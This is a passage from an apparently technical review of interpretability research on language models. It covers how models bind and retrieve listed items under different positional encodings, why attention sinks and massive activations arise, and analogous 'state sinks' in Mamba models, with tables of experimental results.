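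An ordering label is different from a token's position in the text. In a model with RoPE, researchers can change a stored item's apparent position without changing its content. Feng and Steinhardt, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), used this to switch the positions of two items, and the model's answers hardly changed. RoPE's rotations therefore don't hold the binding, but they may still help the model count the items when it creates the labels.

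### Twenty-two models compared

All the models in Gur-Arieh's study used RoPE in every layer. Enouen and Galhotra, in *Shifting Mechanisms*, extended the test to models that treat position differently in different layers. They used 20-item lists and 29 tasks, which come from ten kinds of prompt with questions about different items in each group. Each of 22 models got 1,000 pairs of prompts per task. They then compared the share of positional answers, $P$, with the shares of lexical and reflexive answers, $L$ and $R$, which they together call semantic:

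$$r_{\text{pos}} = \frac{P}{L + R}$$

Thirteen of the models apply the same RoPE in every layer, and the other nine vary it. Gemma 3 uses slower rotations in its global layers, Gemma 4 rotates only some of the coordinate pairs there, and Command R7B and SmolLM3 have some NoPE layers. The ratio was at least 0.59 for all thirteen models with the same RoPE throughout and at most 0.53 for the other nine. The table gives percentages for seven of them. In the remaining cases, the patch had no effect.

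| Model | Positional encoding | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | None of the three | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | same RoPE throughout | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 1.85 |
| Gemma 2 27B | same RoPE throughout | 33.0 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | same RoPE throughout | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 0.59 |
| Command R7B | some NoPE layers | 21.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 30.8 | 0.53 |
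| SmolLM3 3B | some NoPE layers | 18.6 | 16.1 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | slower RoPE in global layers | 20.9 | 19.7 | 42.5 | 14.5 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 2B | partial RoPE in global layers | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 0.28 |

The positional mechanism had the largest single share in all thirteen uniform models and in none of the other nine. In nine of the thirteen, however, the lexical and reflexive answers together outnumbered the positional ones. The split between the two groups holds when Enouen and Galhotra pool the tasks, but not on every task.

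The clean separation between the groups also depends on leaving out answers that fit none of the three mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that these answers tend to fall near the positional answer, so some of them probably come from blurred ordering labels. If all of them did, SmolLM3's ratio would rise to 1.56 and Llama 3.1 8B's to only 1.27, and the groups would overlap.

Missing positional encoding can't explain every low ratio either. Seven of the nine models in the second group are Gemma models, and Gemma 3 has RoPE in every layer. Its global layers use the same frequency setting as Qwen2.5, which has some of the highest ratios. Gemma 3 differs from Qwen2.5 in many other ways, including its training data and its use of five local layers for every global one.

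### A controlled test with small models

For a cleaner comparison, Enouen and Galhotra tested models that Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had trained for *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. Each has 665 million parameters, and all were trained with the same settings. The first has global attention with RoPE in all 30 layers. The second replaces half of the global layers with sliding-window layers that reach back 128 tokens, and keeps RoPE everywhere. The third also removes RoPE from the remaining global layers, as in Muse Glimmer 30B. The table shows percentages on the boxes task after training on 100 billion tokens.

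| Design | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | None of the three | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global attention, RoPE | 17.6 | 56.6 | 1.6 | 24.1 | 0.30 |
| Sliding windows, RoPE everywhere | 19.4 | 46.6 | 2.1 | 31.9 | 0.40 |
| Sliding windows, NoPE in global layers | 10.0 | 68.6 | 1.4 | 20.0 | 0.14 |

Sliding windows alone did not make retrieval more semantic. Also removing RoPE from the global layers roughly halved the ratio compared with the first model. The difference persisted after further training on longer texts, when the ratios were 0.26, 0.27 and 0.13.

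However, the lexical mechanism already dominates in the model with RoPE everywhere. The experiment therefore supports a shift in degree, but it doesn't reproduce the change of dominant mechanism in the larger comparison. This is partly because the task asks for the box, which comes after the object, and that order favours lexical retrieval. The small models were too unreliable on most of the other tasks to be tested on them.

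The comparison also didn't include a model with NoPE in its global layers but without sliding windows, so the result could depend on the combination of the two. Each design had only one training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

### Weaker ordering labels as a possible cause

Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the third design makes ordering labels harder to learn. Its local layers have explicit positions but attend to only 128 tokens, while its global layers attend to the whole text but must infer positions. To test this, they trained linear probes on the residual stream at each box's letter, at the layer just before retrieval. One probe predicted the item's place in the list, and the other predicted which object was in the box.

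| Design | Place in list (chance 5%) | Object (chance about 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Global attention, RoPE | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Sliding windows, RoPE everywhere | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Sliding windows, NoPE in global layers | 82.7% | 99.4% |

Only the order information became less accurate, as the explanation predicts. But 82.7% accuracy is still far above chance, and the evidence comes only from probes. A stronger test would be to weaken the ordering labels in the RoPE model and check whether it shifts towards lexical retrieval.

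The short window may not explain the shift directly, because one window covers most of the 20-item list. A clause such as "the coin is in box D" takes about seven tokens, so the list is only around 140 tokens long. If the window is responsible, it probably acts through what the model learned from much longer training texts. Enouen and Galhotra predict that smaller windows would strengthen the shift, but they had no suitable models to test this.

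Training data may also matter. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks to answer questions about two pairs of arbitrary tokens. They estimated the internal label that links the members of a pair and swapped it for the other pair's label. With varied training data, the swap changed the answer in 100% of cases, both in a transformer and in a network without attention. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, it changed the answer in 23% of cases. Binding labels can therefore form without attention, and their strength depends on the training data. But both networks had explicit position information, so the experiment does not test what happens without it.

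### Better at finding many items, worse at telling similar ones apart

The same three small models also differ in what they can retrieve from long texts. Enouen and Galhotra tested them on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, and on a new task with four competing keys, each made of four hyphenated words. The researchers varied how many of these words all four keys shared. The table shows accuracy in per cent on texts of 16,000 tokens.

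| Task | Global attention, RoPE | Sliding windows, RoPE | Sliding windows, NoPE in global layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return all values of one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Return values for several keys | 35.0 | 38.4 | 85.7 |
| Choose one of four keys, no shared words | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| Choose one of four keys, two shared words | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
| Choose one of four keys, three shared words | 70.8 | 60.2 | 52.6 |

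The NoPE design did far better when it had to return every relevant item, but worse when it had to choose one item and reject similar ones. Its average over all RULER tasks was 58.3, compared with 47.1 for the first model, so the average doesn't show the loss on similar keys. Qiao and colleagues had measured a smaller gain for the same designs, from 47.2 to 52.9.

The long-context gain also appears in other models. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, trained hybrids of 376 million to 1 billion parameters and saw better long-context results when the full-attention layers had no RoPE, whether the hybrids used sliding windows or recurrent layers. Urrutia and Sanchez Macias (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, offer a possible reason. In transformers they trained on two reasoning tasks, individual heads became either positional or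 symbolic, and their analysis indicates that the symbolic mechanisms work better on longer sequences.

It is less certain that the shift in mechanism causes the trouble with similar keys. The second model also lost accuracy on them, although its retrieval was no more semantic than the first model's. But on texts of 32,000 tokens, about half of its errors contained none of the four values and were mostly repetitive nonsense. With two shared words, the second model gave a competing key's value in about 22% of all its answers, compared with 15% for the first model and 44% for the NoPE design. Confusion between keys is therefore much more common in the NoPE design, as Enouen and Galhotra's account predicts.

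This account is incomplete. A model must recognise the requested key among the keys in the text before it can work out that the key is third in the list, and similar keys make recognising it harder too. Ordering labels might help by providing a second, independent clue after a rough match, but none of these experiments tests that.

### Hybrids with recurrent layers

Enouen and Galhotra also ran the 29 tasks on three hybrids with recurrent layers. Qwen3.5 4B, which uses RoPE on part of each attention head, had a ratio of 0.72. Granite 4.0 1B had 0.60 and RecurrentGemma 2B had 0.59, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B.

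Granite's result is the most surprising because its attention layers have no positional encoding. Its ratio should be lower if removing RoPE from global attention is enough to make retrieval strongly semantic. Its Mamba-2 layers may supply order information instead. If so, the same could be true of Kimi K3, which has a similar design, but one small model is weak evidence.

The ratios for Granite and RecurrentGemma are also less informative than they look, because they exclude nearly half of the predictions, which fit none of the three mechanisms. Reflexive retrieval made up less than 10% of the remaining predictions, the lowest share in any model tested.

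These hybrids may use a fourth mechanism, but two explanations are simpler. The ordering labels may be blurred, as they are in the middle of a transformer's list. Or the patch may replace only part of the signal. It changes the residual stream at one layer, but recurrent layers also carry the name of the requested item in their state, and the patch leaves the receiving prompt's state in place. An incomplete patch can have little effect. In the larger Granite 4.0 7B, Zeng and colleagues found that redirecting only the first of two retrieval layers changed the final answer in just 3% to 6% of cases.

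Zeng and colleagues' experiments don't show whether hybrids retrieve by place or by content. Their paired prompts listed the dictionary in the same order, so "mango" and "fourth entry" led to the same value. Kale and colleagues separated the two and found that the name had more influence than the line number in their hybrids. For Granite and RecurrentGemma, a useful next step would be to measure how far the unexplained answers lie from the place in the donor prompt. If blurred ordering labels are responsible, the answers should cluster around that place.

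## Attention sinks under altered softmax and positional encoding

Attention sinks are irrelevant tokens that receive much of a head's attention. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 30% of the head's attention on average. By that measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B have one.

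The leading explanation of attention sinks is that they let a head retrieve nothing, which is otherwise hard with softmax. If that is right, sinks should disappear when a model has another way to retrieve nothing, but survive a change of positional encoding.

### How a head outputs nothing

Many attention heads are needed only occasionally. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives the example of a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. Such a head should add nothing to the residual stream when there is no apostrophe, but its attention weights must sum to one, so it always outputs a weighted average of value vectors.

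Suppose a head reads three tokens whose values are the single numbers 0, 4 and 2.

| Situation | Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to fetch, no sink | 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 |
| Nothing to fetch, first token is a sink | 6, 0, 0 | 99.5%, 0.25%, 0.25% | 0.015 |
| Third token matches, first token is a sink | 6, 0, 10 | 1.8%, 0%, 98.2% | 1.96 |

Without a sink, the head adds 2 to the residual stream even though it found nothing. Lowering all the scores doesn't help, because softmax depends only on the differences between them, so three scores of −100 give the same weights as three scores of 0. With a sink whose value is close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing until another token's score approaches 6. The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it.

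Xiao and colleagues came across sinks while trying to save memory. When they kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens in the KV cache of Llama 2 13B, its perplexity on a long book rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. The second row of the example shows why losing one irrelevant token can do so much damage. If the cache drops the first token, the other two weights jump from 0.25% to 50% each, and the output rises from 0.015 to 3.

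Xiao and colleagues tested whether the first four tokens matter because of their meaning by replacing them all with line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the original tokens. This rules out meaning as the main reason, but testing the softmax explanation requires a model whose attention weights don't have to sum to one.

### Removing the sum-to-one constraint

Gu and colleagues ran that test on models with about 60 million parameters, changing only the attention function. In sigmoid attention, each earlier token gets a weight between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the other tokens, so all of a head's weights can be close to zero.

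| How the model computes weights | Divided by their sum? | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | no | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid | yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Linear attention, positive scores | yes | 53.65% | 4.19 |
| Linear attention | no | 0.00% | 3.99 |

The two sigmoid models provide the clearest evidence, because they differ only in whether the weights are divided by their sum. Dividing them restores the sink and hardly changes the loss. For the models without division, Gu and colleagues had to rescale the weights afterwards to apply the same 30% threshold. At 1 billion parameters, 45.11% of heads had a sink with softmax and 2.46% with undivided sigmoid attention. The sigmoid model's loss was slightly higher (3.10 compared with 3.07).

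In another experiment, each head kept softmax but had an extra learned key that belonged to no token and had a value vector of zero. The sink moved to this key in 73% of heads and disappeared from the first token. When the extra key's value was instead set to increasingly large vectors, the heads gradually went back to the first token. A good sink therefore has to add almost nothing to the head's output, as the explanation predicts.

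### A task that softmax can solve only with a sink

These experiments show what training tends to produce, but Ran-Milo proved that a softmax model must form an attention sink to solve one simple task. Each sequence in the task begins with a start token and contains one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token, and everywhere else it must output zero.

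The theorem covers a model with one attention layer. As its error approaches zero, the weight on the start token approaches one at every position except the trigger. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the head gives an ordinary token substantial weight at a position where the output must be zero.
2. The value matrix must then turn that token into almost nothing.
3. At the trigger, the head must include the same token in its average, but the value matrix has erased it.
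4. Two sequences that differ only in this token therefore get nearly the same output, although their correct answers differ.

The start token avoids this conflict because the average never includes it, so the value matrix can erase it without affecting the average. ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, can solve the task exactly with no weight on the start token. Ran-Milo also trained small models of both kinds on sequences of 16 tokens, and only the softmax models developed sinks.

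The proof makes strong assumptions. The model contains only attention, with no feed-forward network or residual stream that could cancel an unwanted output. Every token already carries a label that marks it as the start, the trigger or neither, and the rest of its content is random and continuous. Error is measured as the worst case over all inputs, so the model can't be slightly wrong on a few of them. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position, and one head in a trained four-layer model had almost no sink. The proof shows why a head that must switch off completely would need a sink, but not how many heads in a language model must do this.

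### Gates

Developers can also keep softmax and let a head shrink its output afterwards. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a sigmoid gate computed from the current token. They trained 15-billion-parameter models on 400 billion tokens and compared several kinds of gate. They measured the sink as the average share of attention that goes to the first token.

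| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation (average over layers) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On the head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On the head's output, limited to 0.5–1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |
| On the head's output, same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On each value | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |

The output gate nearly eliminated the sink and also improved the model. The gate in the third row is a useful control because it adds the same kind of computation but can never reduce the output by more than half. The sink remained with that gate, so the output gate apparently removes the sink because it can close. A gate with the same setting for every input also left most of the sink in place, since a head needs to switch off for some tokens but not others.

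The value gate did less to remove the sink, probably because it depends on the token the head reads from. It can erase that token's value, but it can't adjust to whether the head's output is useful for the current token. When no token has relevant information, the head still has to put its attention weight somewhere.

### Sink logits and the phantom slot

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use another method, in which each head has a learned number $b$, called a sink logit, that enters the softmax as the score of an extra slot:

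$$\tilde a_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The slot has no token and its value is zero, so any attention weight it receives adds nothing to the output. In the three-token example, a sink logit of 6 absorbs the weight that the first token absorbed before, so the first token can function as an ordinary word.

This turns out to be a gate as well. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) contains a short proof. If $Z$ is the sum of $e^{s_j}$ over the real tokens and $a_t$ is the ordinary softmax weight, then

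$$\tilde a_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{Z} \cdot \frac{Z}{Z + e^{b}} = a_t \cdot \sigma(\log Z - b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The gate is nearly closed when no token scores well and opens when one does. In the example, it is 0.007 with three scores of 0 and 0.98 when one of them rises to 10. Qiu's gate is more flexible, because the model learns it separately and it needn't follow the attention scores.

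Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained matched models with and without a sink logit, which adds an extra attention slot that Wang calls the phantom. At 350 million parameters, the model without a sink logit put 11% of its attention on the first token and shrank that token's value vector to 0.36 times the usual length. In the model with a sink logit, the first token received 0.7% of the attention and its value vector had a normal length, while the phantom received 53%.

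The sink logit lowered the loss by 0.0185 at 10 million parameters but by only 0.0052 at 124 million, although the phantom's share of attention grew. Wang suggests that larger models get better at using an ordinary token as a substitute. The result at 350 million parameters is too noisy to show whether the trend continues, because one of the three training runs gained more than ten times as much as either of the others.

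Wang also measured gpt-oss-20b on Wikipedia text. Its twelve sliding-window layers put 48% of their attention on the phantom and 0.3% on the first token. The twelve full-attention layers put 34% on the phantom, but six of them still put between 9% and 17% on the first token. In those six layers, the first token's value vectors were 1.1 to 2.9 times the typical length, so Wang concludes that the layers use the first token as content. This is plausible because a large value vector would make a poor sink, but Wang didn't test what the layers do with it.

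MiniMax had less success with the same method. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the sink logit absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in several others. Perplexity did not consistently improve, so MiniMax left the sink logit out of its final design.

### The GPT-2 circuit

Softmax may explain why models need a sink, but each model still has to single out the first token somehow. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out how the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 does this. GPT-2 adds a learned embedding for each position to the token's vector, and its queries include a learned bias $b_Q$ that is the same for every token. The attention score (before scaling) then has two parts:

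$$q_i \cdot k_j = (x_i W_Q) \cdot k_j + b_Q \cdot k_j$$

The second part doesn't depend on the attending token $i$, so a key that points in the direction of $b_Q$ gets a higher score from every token. The feed-forward network in the first layer turns the first position's embedding into a vector with three extremely large entries. The key matrices in later layers map those entries to a direction close to $b_Q$.

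The experiment used 300 short texts and changed one part of the model at a time. The table shows how much attention the first token received from tokens in the second half of each text, averaged over layers 4 to 11.

| Change | Attention to first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Give the first token the second position's embedding | 1.7% |
| Remove the first token's word embedding | 56.1% |
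| Disconnect the three large entries from the keys | 36.7% |
| Disconnect three random entries | 56.3% |

The sink depends on the position embedding, not on the word. Much of it remains when either of the other two parts is removed, and Ran-Milo and colleagues accept that something else must contribute.

None of the parts of the GPT-2 circuit is necessary for attention sinks in general. Llama models have no learned position embeddings, many models have no query bias, and other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward networks. These models must form sinks differently.

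### Finding the first token from the causal mask

The causal mask provides another way to identify the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is always a single value vector. Every later token can mix several values, and an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, model this with value vectors of length one, where the dot product of any two is $\alpha^2$ on average. The expected squared length of the attention output is

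$$\alpha^2 + (1 - \alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ are the attention weights. The sum is 1 for the first token and smaller for any token that spreads its attention. With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$ and even attention over 16 tokens, the squared length is 0.53 instead of 1. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at the token 64 places later.

The feed-forward networks in the first two layers then amplify this difference into a large vector that points in nearly the same direction whatever the text. Later heads can learn to attend to that direction. When Peng and colleagues removed the special start token from Llama's input, so that an ordinary word came first, the share of heads with a sink fell in the first two layers but hardly changed in the rest (95.35% without the token, 95.39% with it).

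Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this account in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026). They forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself in every layer, as the first token does. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of heads in which it was a sink rose from 0.1% to 74%. The share also rose in four other models, though only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B.

Mistral seems to rely on the start token itself. Without that token, the share of its heads with a sink fell from 87% to 2%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, which prevents most tokens in a long text from attending to the first one, but they leave testing this explanation to later work. When Kiya and colleagues swapped the start token with the sixteenth token, Mistral's main sink moved with the start token. In Llama 3.2 3B, the start token became a sink in its new position and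 the first position also remained a sink, so this model can form sinks based on either the token or the position.

The attention-sink circuits in GPT-2 and Llama behave differently on text made of one repeated token. In Llama, all the value vectors in such a text are identical, so averaging them gives the same result at every position and the first token no longer stands out. Gu and colleagues found that Llama's sinks disappeared completely on these texts, but 62% of heads in GPT-2 XL still had one because its position embeddings mark the first position. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports the same contrast between GPT-2 and Llama 2.

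### Changing the positional encoding

The causal mask stays in place when the positional encoding changes, so sinks should survive without RoPE. Gu and colleagues trained the same small model with six encodings, and all six versions developed sinks. The share of heads with a sink was 18% with RoPE, 20% with no positional encoding and 33% with learned position embeddings. This is the best evidence on the question because each version was trained with its encoding from the start.

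Kiya's paper tests whether the first token becomes a sink because RoPE gives its key a particular rotation. Despite its title, the paper keeps RoPE and changes only the first key's rotation, replacing it with the rotation for a random later position. In Llama 2 7B, 92.7% of heads still had a sink, compared with 93.1% before, and the change was also small in three other models. In Mistral, which had few sinks without its start token, the share rose from 3% to 15%. Because all the other queries and keys kept their rotations, the experiment shows only that the sink doesn't depend on the first key's exact angle.

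RoPE does affect sinks in texts longer than those the model trained on. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) describes a typical head as having queries on one side of the origin and most keys on the other, so their scores are negative. The first token's key lies near the origin, so its score is close to zero and therefore higher than the rest. At distances beyond those in training, RoPE rotates the queries and keys so that some of them overlap, and their positive scores exceed the sink's. Attention to the sink fell to zero beyond the training length with RoPE but stayed stable without it. This may partly explain why the models that Gelberg and colleagues retrained without RoPE did better on long texts.

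Sink logits can also provide a positional signal. Suppose a head attends to $n$ identical tokens whose scores all equal the sink logit. Together the tokens receive $n/(n+1)$ of the weight, so the output is half their shared value vector after one token and two thirds of it after two. With ordinary softmax and no positional encoding, the output would be the same for every $n$. A model without positional encoding could in principle use this difference to count tokens. *Attention Needs to Focus* gives a related explanation for why gpt-oss keeps its sink on repeated tokens.

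### Massive activations

The three large entries in GPT-2 are examples of massive activations, which are often more than a thousand times larger than typical entries. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how they usually appear and disappear in a transformer. One or two early layers, usually through their feed-forward networks, write the large values into a few coordinates of a few tokens. The values stay there through most of the network because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Near the end, one or more layers cancel them by writing values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the large values appear in the second layer and are cancelled in the second-last.

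The affected coordinates become large together and in almost fixed proportions. Sun and colleagues traced this to the feed-forward network, which strongly increases all of them at once when a token's input vector points in one particular direction.

Massive activations help make a sink because each layer normalises its input, rescaling every token's vector to the same length. If a vector has 4,096 entries, one of them 2,000 and the others around 1, normalising it to a length of 64 makes the large entry about 64 and the others about 0.03. A token without a massive activation would keep its entries at around 1. Normalisation therefore removes nearly everything specific to the first token, and the layer computes almost the same key for it in every text. Heads can learn queries that match this key.

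The order in which massive activations and sinks appear fits this account. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) goes further and argues that sinks result from massive activations, not from softmax.

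Attention sinks and massive activations can each occur without the other. Qiu's value gate reduced the largest activations from 1,053 to 125, but 29.7% of attention still went to the first token. Sun and colleagues removed massive activations by changing the normalisation, and the sinks remained. When Kiya and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B a text made of one repeated token, they found massive activations at every position but no sink, with attention spread over the whole text.

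The argument against softmax also does not easily explain why sigmoid attention removes both sinks and massive activations. A better explanation is that softmax creates the need for a sink, and massive activations are the usual way to build one in models that normalise each layer's input. This also helps explain why *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that completely removing sinks from a model made it worse, while Qiu's nearly sink-free models improved. Removing sinks from a model that relied on them throughout training takes away its means of switching heads off, whereas a model trained with gates never needed sinks.

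### Recognising an idle head

The function of a sink therefore doesn't have to depend on any particular circuit. Peng and colleagues compared two designs that provide this function. One used Qiu's output gates, and the other kept ordinary softmax but reserved a few coordinates of the residual stream for the first token, which made it an especially distinctive sink. In 1-billion-parameter models, 0.5% of heads had a sink with the gates and 71% with the reserved coordinates. Their average benchmark scores were 54.55 and 54.60, respectively, both above the ordinary transformer's 52.26. The two designs also scored within 0.05 points of each other at two other learning rates. These results suggest that a model can do equally well with almost no sinks or with very strong ones, although the match could partly be a coincidence because gates may also help for other reasons.

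A head can be idle without showing a sink, which complicates interpretability. In an ordinary transformer, researchers can find idle heads by looking for attention to the first token. In gpt-oss, an idle head's weight goes to the phantom, which a common software implementation removes before returning the attention weights. Wang recovered the phantom's weight by subtracting the sum of the returned weights from one. Rescaling the returned weights to sum to one can instead make a head that is 99% idle look as if it is attending closely to a few words.

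Gated heads are easier to misread, because their softmax weights sum to one and look normal even when the gate is closed. The attention map then shows which tokens the head scored highest, but the head writes almost nothing from them to the residual stream. Multiplying each weight by the gate and by the length of the value vector would better estimate what the head contributes. This applies to models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, whose softmax layers have output gates.

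## Sinks and massive activations in recurrent and hybrid models

If sinks exist because softmax weights must sum to one, a purely recurrent model should have none, just as the small ReLU-attention models that Ran-Milo trained had none. Two papers from 2026 nevertheless report something like a sink in Mamba. The quantities they measure differ from each other and from a transformer's attention sink.

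### Mamba's write gate at boundary tokens

Mamba computes a step size, $\Delta_t$, from each token and uses it twice when it updates a channel's part of the state, $h_t$:

$$h_t = e^{-a\Delta_t}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, B_t\, x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the channel's input, $B_t$ is a vector computed from the token, and $a$ is a learned decay rate. A larger step size writes the current token more strongly and erases more of the past. With $a = 1$, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state, while a step size of 2 keeps 14% and writes the new token 20 times as strongly.

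Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, use "state sink" to mean this gate's tendency to open unusually wide at boundary tokens, such as the start token and line breaks. They studied seven Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They called a unit a start-token specialist if its gate opened much wider than usual for the start token but not for other boundary tokens. In Mamba-1, each channel has its own gate, and 19% to 29% of channels were specialists. In Mamba-2, all the channels in a head share one gate, and 5% to 8% of heads were specialists.

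To test whether the specialists matter, Jiang and Zhang hid an item in a text of 1,024 tokens and checked whether the model could retrieve it. Mamba-1 2.8B and Mamba-2 2.7B both succeeded in 30 of 30 trials. After they set the specialists' output to zero, both models failed every time. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units caused no failures.

A trial counted as successful if the average loss on the answer was below 3 nats, the unit of a loss based on natural logarithms. A token's loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so 3 nats corresponds to a probability of about 5% per token. Removing the specialists from Mamba-2 raised the average loss from 0.03 to 9.70 nats, equivalent to a fall in probability from 97% to 0.006%.

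A stricter control removed the non-specialists whose gates had the strongest average activation. Mamba-2 still retrieved the item in all 30 trials, but Mamba-1 failed all of them, so Mamba-1's failure isn't specific to removing start-token specialists. Mamba-2 2.7B also has 1,810 heads whose gates respond to two kinds of boundary, seven times as many as the 254 specialists. With all 1,810 removed, the model still succeeded in 40% of trials.

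### Other heads with the same effect

Jiang and Zhang then chose a second set of 254 heads in Mamba-2 2.7B by ranking heads by activation instead of requiring them to specialise. The two sets shared only 13 heads. Removing the specialists raised the loss on the eight tokens after the start token by 1.70 nats more than removing random heads did, and removing the second set raised it by 2.40. In the 1.3B model, where the sets shared 11 of 251 heads, the figures were 0.81 and 3.22. The first method therefore finds important heads, but not the whole mechanism.

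The few heads the two sets share could still give them the same effect, so the researchers removed the shared and unshared heads separately. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, minus the rise from removing the same number of random heads. A negative number means less damage than random removal.

| Model and tokens tested | Shared heads | Other specialists | Rest of second set |
|---|---|---|---|
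| 1.3B, after the start token | 1.02 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.21 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, after the start token | 1.26 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 3.40 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

The last row is the only one where both groups of unshared heads matter more than random ones. In the 1.3B model, the specialists' effect seems to come from the 11 shared heads, and the other 240 matter less than random heads. The evidence that two almost separate sets can each produce the effect is therefore weaker than the small overlap suggests. But in three of the four rows, heads that the specialist test missed also matter.

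### Changing the gate without silencing the head

Jiang and Zhang selected the specialists by their gates, so they also tested whether the gates' response to boundary tokens explains the damage. In Mamba-2, they removed the token-dependent part of the specialists' step size, or set it to its median. The loss changed by at most 0.16 nats, enough to lower the probability of the correct token by about 15%. Setting the same heads' output to zero raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, which lowers that probability by a factor of about 4.5 to 1,500.

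The specialist heads in Mamba-2 are therefore important, but very little of their effect depends on their gates opening wider at boundary tokens. With the gate changed, each head still writes and forgets at a learned default rate.

In Mamba-1, setting the step size to zero raised the loss after the start token by 3.02 nats in the smallest model and 1.71 in the largest. This is a harsher intervention because it also removes the default rate, so the channel can't write anything. Setting the step size to its median raised the loss by only 0.30 and 0.39 nats. The gate may matter more in Mamba-1, but much of the apparent difference between the two versions comes from using different interventions.

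An attention sink helps a head do nothing, whereas the specialists are needed for retrieval. Jiang and Zhang conclude that the state sink is unlike an attention sink, whose heads they describe as replaceable. This contrast is less clear in their own tests on Pythia, a family of transformers, where removing the heads that attend to the start token raised the loss by 0.59 to 2.22 nats more than removing random heads. This can happen if the heads are usually idle but important when active.

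The units that form the state sink are also hard to identify. Jiang and Zhang compared the specialists with the units that scored highest on four other measures, including the size of a unit's inputs and how long information survives in its state. They expected an overlap above 0.4 for at least three of the measures, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The overlap was between 0.07 and 0.15 for all four, slightly above the 0.05 expected by chance.

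### A theory of first-token attraction

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives a second account of sinks in Mamba, based on how token vectors change over many layers, with depth treated as time. Each layer moves a token's vector slightly, and normalisation keeps its length at one, so the vectors move over the surface of a sphere. Earlier tokens influence later ones, but not the reverse.

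In the simplified version of their model, the first token doesn't move, because no earlier token can pull it elsewhere. The second token feels a pull only from the first. If $f$ is the cosine similarity between the two, then in the simplest case

$$\frac{df}{dt} = c\, f\,(1 - f^2), \qquad c > 0$$

If $f$ starts at 0.2, it rises to 1, and the second token ends up pointing in the same direction as the first. If it starts at −0.2, it falls to −1, and the second token ends up pointing in the opposite direction. It stays at 0 only if it starts at exactly 0. As the first two tokens approach the same line, they both pull on the third, so it usually moves to that line too, and the same happens to each later token. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for almost every starting arrangement, all tokens converge exponentially fast to the first token's direction or its opposite.

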